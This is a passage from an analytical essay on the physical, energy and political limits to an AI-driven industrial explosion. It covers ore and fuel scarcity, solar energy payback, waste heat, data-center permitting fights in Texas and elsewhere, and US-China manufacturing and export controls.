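American aircraft production grew for about five years during the war, too short a time to run out of ore or fuel. An industry that grew 1,000-fold might run out of both. Oil would probably run short first, then copper. The last limit on Earth would be the heat that the machines give off.

### Ore grades and reserves

The grade of an ore is the share of the rock that is metal. Miners usually take the richest ore first, so the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. At that grade, a mine has to process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper.

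Reserves are the deposits that companies could mine profitably now. Resources also include deposits that may become worth mining later, and some counts add deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Copper reserves would last 43 years at the present rate of mining, but higher prices and new discoveries keep turning resources into reserves, so copper won't necessarily run out then.

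*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew. It assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the equipment, because the mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock. Smelting costs stay the same, since mines first concentrate the ore to a standard purity. The table also includes fuels, whose costs rise as companies turn to deeper, more difficult deposits.

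| Equipment per tonne or barrel, compared with today | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | about 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | about 2 | Not possible | Not possible |

Iron and aluminium are so common that geology hardly limits their supply. Even the poorest iron ores in use are about 30% iron, and the best are about 60%.

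Copper is the metal most likely to run short. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy ten times as large would need another 7.2 billion tonnes. Estimates of all the copper in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. The table's figure of 3.3 is therefore too low unless builders replace much of the copper with something else, and Binder doubts that the trend holds that far.

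Copper may become far more expensive to extract once the ore contains less than about 0.1% copper. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float or wash out of the crushed rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that in poorer rock, copper atoms are mostly scattered inside ordinary silicate minerals. A plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

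Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so growth would slow surprisingly little if metals became harder to mine. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, his growth rate on emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Extending his figures gives a rate of about 0.6 for a 100-fold increase and about 0.2 for a 1,000-fold increase. So even mining below the 0.1% barrier might be practical at the low end of Skinner's range, though not at the high end.

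Long before that, manufacturers would switch to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which matters more in a robot's wrist than in a substation. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that mines produce each year, smelting the aluminium would take about 20 gigawatts, as much as the world's AI servers use on average.

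Nickel has fewer rich deposits than most metals. The seabed of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific, holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps, about twice the reserves on land. As of 2025, nobody had mined these lumps commercially.

### Gold, silver and oil

Binder's estimates leave out gold and silver. One reader of his first post calculated that producing as much of both as today from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, which is plausible. Common rock contains about 4 grams of gold per 1,000 tonnes, so matching the roughly 3,500 tonnes that mines now produce each year would require processing nearly 900 billion tonnes of rock. At $130 a tonne, that would cost about as much as the whole world produces in a year.

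But industry doesn't need nearly that much gold. Electronics uses less than a tenth of what mines produce, and people already hold more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. That would supply electronics for centuries at today's rate, or for several years at 100 times that rate. Silver is a more serious problem because industry uses much more of it, particularly in solar panels. Copper can replace silver in many of these uses, but that would increase demand for copper.

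Oil differs from metals because people burn most of it. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that 500 billion of the barrels used went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Doubling those buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what people would burn for other purposes in the meantime. An economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the world could still recover.

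Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Another reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, so vehicles could keep running after the oil ran out. Climate is a stronger reason than scarcity to stop using fossil fuels, because an economy that burned enough coal to grow tenfold would cause catastrophic warming. Growth on this scale would therefore have to run mostly on electricity from other sources.

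### Rare earths and gallium

Some materials are plentiful in the ground but scarce as finished products. The rare earths, for example, are a group of metals that occur together, and manufacturers need a few of them for the strong magnets in robot motors. Reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, more than 200 times what the world produced in 2024. But the metals are hard to separate because they are so alike chemically that a plant has to pass them through hundreds of tanks of solvent. China does about 90% of the separation.

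Dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot, is the scarcest of the important rare earths. It makes up so little of the ore that companies may have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each extra tonne of dysprosium. If a humanoid robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets that are 3% dysprosium, ten million robots would need 900 tonnes of dysprosium, which would mean processing another 45,000 to 90,000 tonnes of rare earths. That is a manageable 12–23% of world production in 2024, but a billion robots would require 100 times as much, far more than the world produced that year.

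An automated economy could mine the extra ore and stockpile the metals it didn't need. Manufacturers could also use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but motors would be heavier because these magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

Processing limits the supply of gallium even more clearly. Chipmakers use gallium in radio chips and efficient power converters. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year contain more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium. The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, nearly all of it in China, because few refineries elsewhere have the equipment to recover it. Companies could add that equipment to their refineries without opening new mines. Shortages of gallium and rare earths could therefore delay the production of chips and robots in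 the first few years, but they are unlikely to limit growth for long.

### Energy payback

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on these panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, even if it used all their output to make more panels and nothing else limited its growth. At that rate, compounded continuously, it would double every 6.9 days.

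Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Binder used the 2017 input-output tables to calculate what this would mean for an automated economy that runs its plants for the hours they would run in an emergency and spends nothing on facilities for human workers.

| Source of energy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
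| Electricity from solar panels as built today | 0.48 | 17 months |

Neither figure allows for construction delays. In the solar version, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting everything its suppliers need, which is far longer than any other industry's. If energy were free, the economy on the present mix could grow at about 1.5 a year, limited by the production of machine tools and steel. Cheap energy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for very fast growth.

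Solar power expands much more slowly when it needs storage. In a separate calculation with 2023 costs, an economy running on solar panels alone grows at a rate of 0.61 a year, which falls to 0.37 with four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is far too little storage to last the night, and Binder agreed. He concludes in his August 2026 article that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

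### Solar panels built to last a year

Using less energy per kilogram of material, or using less material, would shorten the payback time. The first option has limited potential because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires to turn ore into metal. Binder therefore asks how little material a solar power system could contain.

His answer is a system that lasts one year. Most of a normal panel's weight protects it so that it can survive about 25 years outdoors. In a fast-growing economy, panels and other equipment wouldn't need to last that long.

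Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that half a micrometre is enough. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make, and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place. At that rate, the panel takes 1.2 days to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

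Delivering steady power to a distant factory takes much more equipment. The table shows the payback time for a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 megajoules | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 megajoules | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 megajoules | 2.0 days |
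| Total | 0.90 megajoules | 10.4 days |

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they take far less energy to make.

The 10.4 days leaves out the factories. In a slowly growing economy, a smelter makes metal for decades, so the energy used to build it adds almost nothing to each tonne. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal so far. Binder estimates that an aluminium smelting cell takes about 16 days to process as much energy as it took to build. Adding up all 36 processes gives an equation for the growth rate r per day:

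r = 1 / (10.4 + 154r)

The term 154r is the extra payback time due to the factories, and it rises with the growth rate r because faster growth makes the average factory younger. Solving for r gives about 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | With delays as well |
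|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Several parts of this design are unproven. Nobody makes two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and a thin film would have to survive a year of rain, heat and ultraviolet light. The record efficiency of 28% is for small laboratory cells, while Binder assumes 25% for whole panels. The battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of the caesium and iodine in the perovskite would run out before the system supplied 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and a different recipe might avoid caesium.

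The estimates for factories are more speculative than those for panels. Binder had Claude estimate the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build. Most plants take two to three weeks in these estimates, whereas even Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. But the doubling time doesn't depend much on these estimates. If every plant took 168 days, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage. Using the amount of equipment in today's factories, with no delays, also gives about a month.

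Binder's calculation is good evidence that energy needn't limit an advanced economy to doubling once a year, but it doesn't show that the economy could double every month. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire, and Binder accepts that these may be slower to expand.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Forethought estimates how many robots the Earth could support by assuming that they use 5% of the sunlight that reaches it. Total sunlight is about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the robots would have 10¹⁶ watts. That is enough for 100 trillion humanoids if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses. Binder assumes that a robot uses about a kilowatt, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion.

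People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and nine doublings would bring that to 10¹⁶. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that much added heat would be about 20 watts per square metre.

| Doublings of energy use from today | Power used | Heat per square metre of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.04 watts |
| 3 | 160 terawatts | 0.3 watts |
| 6 | 1,280 terawatts | 2.5 watts |
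| 9 | 10,240 terawatts | 20 watts |

For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and is expected to warm the planet by about 3°C. If the climate responded in proportion, 20 watts per square metre would warm it by about 15°C. Forethought warns that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. Much of the planet would become uninhabitable at a small fraction of that level.

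How much heat a power source adds to the Earth depends on where its energy comes from. A fusion plant releases energy that would have stayed in its fuel. If it turned 40% of its heat into electricity, each joule of electricity would add 2.5 joules of heat. Solar power beamed from orbit also adds heat, because it brings in energy that would have missed the planet. If the receiver turned 85% of the beam into electricity, each joule of electricity would add about 1.2 joules of heat.

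Solar panels on the ground absorb sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than the ground they cover. Suppose a panel receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, reflects 10% of it and delivers 40 watts as electricity. On dark ground that reflects 15%, the panel adds 10 watts of heat, or 0.25 joules for each joule of electricity. On pale desert that reflects 35%, it adds 50 watts, or 1.25 joules. Ground-based solar therefore adds much less heat than fusion for the same electricity, but it loses its advantage over space power on pale desert unless the panels reflect the light they can't use.

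Land area would also limit solar power on the ground. Covering all the world's land with Binder's film would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, a little over eight doublings from today's level.

Waste heat is an old argument against endless growth. In 2022 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam later found that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. The same physics would limit an industrial explosion, but much sooner. Nine doublings take about 270 years at Murphy's rate and 18 years if energy use doubles every two years.

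Industry could keep growing in space, where machines would radiate their heat away from the Earth. Computing could also grow much further without using more energy, since today's chips are far from Landauer's limit.

### The fastest possible replication

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. Some bacteria double within hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to rebuild a modern economy, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit flies grow from egg to adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions their numbers double in days. Rat numbers double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could eventually double.

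Several readers thought this was too slow. One compared it to treating the speed of a cheetah as the upper limit for a machine. Evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design, so a very capable AI might do better. Another suggested breeding masses of insect-like creatures and merging them into large living robots, as metamorphosis turns a caterpillar into a moth, though nobody knows how to do this.

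The cheetah objection is right that an animal's speed shows what is possible without setting an upper limit. But animals can also overstate how fast industry could grow, because fruit flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, while an industry has to collect its own energy and refine its own materials. Duckweed and algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight. They can double in a few days or less, though they don't have to smelt metal or send power across a continent.

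Anything that runs on sunlight has a firmer limit, set by its energy payback time, which is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. For Binder's simplest system, this would be 0.4 days if every material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows. At that rate, the system would need at least about seven hours to double, even if its factories took nothing to build and there were no delays. Forethought's median extrapolation ends with robots doubling every few hours, which would require nearly perfect manufacturing or another source of energy.

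Nanotechnology wouldn't remove this limit. Microscopic machines that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would still need batteries and wires, so Binder expects their energy supply to take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Growth on Earth could not last long at such speeds. An economy that doubled its energy use every two weeks would go from today's level to 10¹⁶ watts in about four months.

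## Permits, land and political resistance

Even if robots could build a factory in weeks, it would still need a site and permits. Permits for a large US fab now take 12 to 18 months. That delay matters little when the economy doubles every few decades, but it could matter a great deal if the economy were doubling every year.

### How a delay slows growth

Governments can make each project wait for approval, limit the number of projects, or ban them. Waiting for approval has the same effect on growth as a construction delay, because the equipment for a new factory sits idle while the rest of the economy keeps doubling.

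If companies pay for a factory when they apply for its permit, a wait of T years lowers the growth rate from g₀ to g, where

g = g₀ × e^(−gT)

| Doubling time with no wait | With a one-year wait | With a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20.7 years | 21.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| 3 months | 8 months | 1 year |

Companies can avoid most of this cost by applying before they buy anything. But if an industry doubles every year and permits take two years, companies have to apply now for four times as much new capacity as they are building today. Some will apply for more sites than they need, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

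A cap on new factories does little harm at first, but the harm grows over time. Suppose an economy has 100 factories and could double that number every year, but the government approves only 100 new ones a year. The cap makes no difference in the first year, but after ten years there are 1,100 factories instead of about 102,000. If permit waits instead made each doubling take two years, there would be 3,200. The waits would leave the economy with fewer factories than the cap for the first five years, and the cap would leave it with fewer after that.

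The effect of a ban depends on how much of the industry it covers. If a ban froze two fifths of an industry and the rest kept doubling every year, the total would never be more than about nine months behind where it would have been without the ban, even if no company moved out of the banned area. A one-year ban on all construction would do more damage. It would leave an industry that grows by 10% a year 9% smaller than it would have been, and one that doubles every year 50% smaller.

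### Environmental reviews for fabs

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. A privately funded fab usually doesn't need one, but taking a federal grant under the CHIPS Act of 2022 could make a review necessary.

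Congress has since loosened the rules. In 2023 it set deadlines of two years for full statements and one year for shorter assessments. The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 exempted CHIPS projects that began construction by the end of that year, received only loans or loan guarantees, or got no more than 10% of their cost from the program.

The exemption left state and local approvals in place, along with federal air and water permits. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete permit application for a major source of pollution. Micron announced its New York memory fab in October 2022 and broke ground more than three years later, in January 2026. That wait was longer than the average construction time for fabs in VerWey's data. A slump in the memory market may explain part of the delay.

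### Federal help for data centers

In January 2025 President Biden told federal agencies to lease land for AI data centers. In July President Trump replaced that order with a broader one, which covers data centers that need more than 100 MW, along with their power lines and generators. It directed agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review and to offer federal land. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for data centers. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to consider faster grid studies for data centers that agree to cut their power use when supplies are short.

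Congress is considering a bill that would ease federal permits for energy projects and stop utilities from charging residents for the grid upgrades that large data centers need, according to *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, a post by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group.

These steps help most where a federal agency controls the land or the money. A data center on private land mainly needs zoning approval from a town or county, environmental permits from the state, and a connection from the local utility.

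### The Texas pause

Before a large data center connects to the grid, engineers have to check whether existing lines and power plants can supply it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, planned to study sites of 75 MW or more together in a process called Batch Zero. Most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT would then separate the projects it had already studied enough from those that needed more study, and publish results by April 9, 2027.

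By August, more than 1,800 projects had requested connections to the Texas grid for a total of over 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record demand was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue before any more could move forward. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, owners, electricity and water use, and plans to limit noise (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped letting new data centers of 75 MW or more draw power. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) maintained that this was not a moratorium, but developers still had to wait.

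The order probably didn't cover the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's area or sites powered only by their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The second exception may have been large, because about half of the data center capacity planned in Texas would generate at least some of its own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

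Abbott largely closed this gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits still got through until the regulator shut down its automated filing system.

ERCOT also sorted the queue in September. The results are in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

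| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Already studied enough | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Needs study in Batch Zero | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Only 13% of the power in the table belonged to projects in the top group, so the 474 GW was a poor measure of what companies would build. The head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the 474 GW would never arrive.

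Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Two weeks later the environmental regulator was issuing permits again, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data center (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). As of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended the pause on grid connections, although some news reports said Texas had lifted its freeze. ERCOT's audit findings are due on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

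Hinojosa wants a new pause on data-center permits from January 19 until the legislature passes stricter rules. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause lasting until those rules take effect in September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW and leave the United States with 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved.

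### Moratoria and public opinion

New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July 2026. For one year, it stops state environmental permits for data centers that could use 50 MW or more (Linklaters, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a $550 million project in a former mill town (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). New Mexico's governor-elect has promised to start a pause on her first day, and lawmakers there are discussing an 18-month pause (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026).

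Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data center construction. Those states hold 41% of planned US data center capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026).

Local restrictions are much more common. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 local moratoria, which it defines as temporary legal pauses, by September 2026. SemiAnalysis checked the active ones against records of thousands of projects. The affected areas had about 21 GW of planned data centers, but the moratoria would probably delay only 2.3 GW, including 0.8 GW from New York's pause. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of new capacity in 2027, so the delays amount to about 6% of a year's construction.

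Most moratoria missed their targets because they freeze new applications and don't cancel existing approvals. Some also expired before a developer needed a permit. The count leaves out the Texas permit pause, which was still in force at the time.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that opponents blocked more than 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first four months of 2026, but developers may still build these projects elsewhere.

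So far, resistance has done little to slow the industry as a whole. Cleanview used satellite images to estimate that developers started 8.4 GW of data centers from July to September, down 28% from the previous quarter. But they started another 4.6 GW in October alone, and 58 GW was under construction.

Public opposition is nonetheless broad. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose data centers in their area, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. A Quinnipiac poll in July found that 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, with agreement across parties (Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026)). By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures and favoured tighter controls in 46, according to Ballotpedia's count (Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data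 centers after midterm backlash* (2026)).

Ballot measures tend to appear where people are already angry about data centers, so they overstate opposition elsewhere. Many are also not outright bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that some of the November measures apply only to sites above 25 MW and others last only 180 days.

### Faster approvals in China, the Gulf and special zones

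Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental impact report once they receive it. The two-year American deadline includes writing the report, so the two aren't directly comparable. Tesla's Shanghai plant is a better guide to how long the whole process takes. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018 and began construction six months later. The city badly wanted the plant, so an ordinary project might take longer.

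The United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and by October its developers said construction of the first gigawatt was well under way. The slow permit in this case was an American export licence for the chips the campus needed. The US government didn't authorise a large shipment to the Emirati company behind the project until November.

Other governments could try to match this speed in special economic zones, which have looser rules or lower taxes than the rest of the country. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed "special compute zones" in the United States where data centers and their power plants would get faster approval.

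Shenzhen is the most successful existing zone. China opened it in 1980 in a mostly rural county of about 300,000 people, and more than 17 million now live there. But it had Hong Kong's money and port next door, and a huge supply of migrant workers. The economist Jin Wang found in 2013 that China's zones brought in foreign investment without displacing domestic investment, but that later zones brought smaller benefits. Susanne Frick and colleagues used night-time light to measure the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries, and found that on average the zones grew no faster than the countries they were in.

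A zone also has to cover the permits that cause the delay. SpaceX planned a data center on land that Brownsville, Texas, had removed from its city limits. The removal put the site outside the city's moratorium but couldn't exempt SpaceX from the state's pause on air permits.

### Whether restraint can last

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts it could stop one. If one American state banned robot factories, companies would build them next door and the neighbouring state would profit. A national ban would give other countries the same opportunity. Suppose two states start with equal industries, but one state's industry doubles every year while permits slow the other's doubling time to two years. After six years, the first state would have eight times as much industry as the second.

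The AI Now Institute describes a data center project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis but still affected many of the same people. The Economist's Archie Hall, quoted in Tom's Hardware, guesses that moratoria will change where companies build more than how much.

Yet Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon introduced their own restrictions within two months, rather than rushing to attract the data centers New York had turned away. AI advocates had feared this, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). The states may have acted partly because a data center employs few people once it is running and can raise electricity bills across a region. A state would find it much harder to refuse robot factories that made it several times richer.

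States could also act together through Congress. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium (McGuireWoods, 2026). Companies would not be able to avoid it by moving to another state, though they could still go abroad.

Companies that moved abroad would still need chips and the machines to make them. A few governments could withhold these, since ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and Nvidia is American. Robots would be harder to control because many more countries can make motors and gears. Control over chips would weaken if an automated economy could make its own lithography machines, but that would probably take many years.

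Resistance may grow along with construction. The Center on Global Energy Policy counted more than 190 bills on data centers introduced by state legislators in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024. Some governments now write restrictions before any developer has proposed a project (Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026)). An industry that doubled every year would need twice as much land and power each year, and would reach many communities that have never had to think about it.

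Companies might overcome some of this opposition with money. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit to 14 years of grid service and provide up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. For a gigawatt, that is up to $1.5 billion, or about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt at Colossus 2. A company with a serious project can afford that, but a speculator probably can't. Payments would do less to win over people who fear losing their jobs to robots.

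Binder is probably right that one state or country couldn't hold back an industrial explosion for long by itself. But a temporary pause could matter a great deal if the main chip-producing countries agreed to it, because an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years.

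## Manufacturing capacity and national advantage

If industry doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rivals would be ahead by a factor of four. How much that lead mattered would depend on how much industry each country had at the start and how fast it grew afterwards.

### Base, starting date and growth rate

Suppose a rival starts late but has k times as much industry, and both countries take D years to double. The rival keeps up if its delay is no longer than

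D × log₂ k years

If industry doubles every year, a country with three times its rival's industrial base can start 1.6 years later and still match it. If doubling takes two years, it can start 3.2 years later, because a head start matters less when growth is slow. Growth would probably be slow at first. If the first doubling takes five to ten years, a country two years into it has only 15–32% more industry than when it began, so its original base matters far more than its head start.

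Even a small difference in growth rate eventually outweighs any head start, but the industrial explosion might end first. If a leader doubles every year, a rival that grows 10% faster gains a tenth of a doubling each year. It would need 20 years to close a fourfold gap, and by then both would have passed the limits that waste heat sets on Earth. A rival that grows 50% faster, doubling every eight months, would catch up in four years.

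### What each country makes now

China produces about 28% of the world's manufacturing value added, compared with 17% for the United States, 15% for the eurozone and 5% for Japan, according to World Bank data in Aris (2026), *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*. In 2004 the American share was 22% and China's was below 10%.

The last column of the table uses the formula above to show how long an American head start China's larger base would offset, assuming yearly doubling.

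| | China | United States | Ratio | Head start offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.66 trillion | $2.91 trillion | 1.6 | 0.7 years |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 | 3.2 years |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | 540 GW | 53 GW | 10 | 3.3 years |
| Steel produced, 2025 | 961 million tonnes | 82 million tonnes | 12 | 3.6 years |

The first row uses World Bank figures from The Global Economy's *China* and Trading Economics' *United States*. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026). The power figures come from the two governments' energy agencies and the steel figures from the World Steel Association.

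Expensive products such as medicines and aircraft raise the United States' value added. Robots, power plants and steel are closer to what an industrial explosion would need first, so China's advantage is probably larger than the first row suggests. The power row overstates China's advantage because most of its new capacity is solar and wind, which on average run well below their maximum output. The energy research group Ember found that China's electricity demand grew about five times as much as America's in 2024.

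China's position is much weaker in advanced chips.

| | China's share | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots shipped, 2025 | About 80% | Tesla and Figure shipped about 150 each |
| Machine tools produced, 2024 | About a third | Germany and Japan come next |
| Refining of strategic minerals, 2024 | About 70% on average | Varies by mineral |
| Capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, 2022 | Almost none | Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% |
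| EUV lithography machines | None | All from ASML |
| Computing power of AI supercomputers, 2025 | 15% | United States 75% |

These estimates come, in order, from the research firm Omdia, the German machine tool association VDW, the International Energy Agency and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, with the last row from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

China's lead is also less clear in quality than in quantity. Foreign companies supplied 45% of the robots it installed in 2025, and their installations grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese suppliers. China has 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, far fewer than Germany's 449 and Japan's 446, according to The Robot Report. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's index of manufacturing strength places China in the second tier, alongside Germany and Japan, according to CGTN (2025).

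China's lead is not certain to widen. Its manufacturing value added was lower in dollars in 2024 than in 2021. Its industrial output grew by 5.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to The Manila Times' *China's industrial output sees growth extended in Jan-May period* (2026), and at that rate would take 13 years to double. ITIF's *A New Study Finds the US Share of Global Manufacturing Will Fall* (2025) reports a United Nations projection that the American share of global manufacturing will drop to 11% by 2030, but that would be a very steep fall from 17% in 2024.

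### Export controls in both directions

The United States and China each depend on goods that the other controls, and in 2025 both tried to exploit this. In April the United States required licences to export the H20 to China, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold stock and orders. That month China required licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

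The United States responded by restricting sales of chip design software to China. By July it had lifted those restrictions and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, while China was approving more magnet exports.

In October China announced much broader rules, which covered some foreign products with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later, China agreed to suspend the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China kept the April licences, and the United States kept its ban on the best chips and many of the tools for making them.

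Control over the supply of cheap chips can also give a country leverage. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from the company's packaging plant in China. The chips often cost only cents each, but without them Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico.

The United States has since loosened its chip controls further. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers. Governments can also restrict AI models. Binder notes that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put export controls on it.

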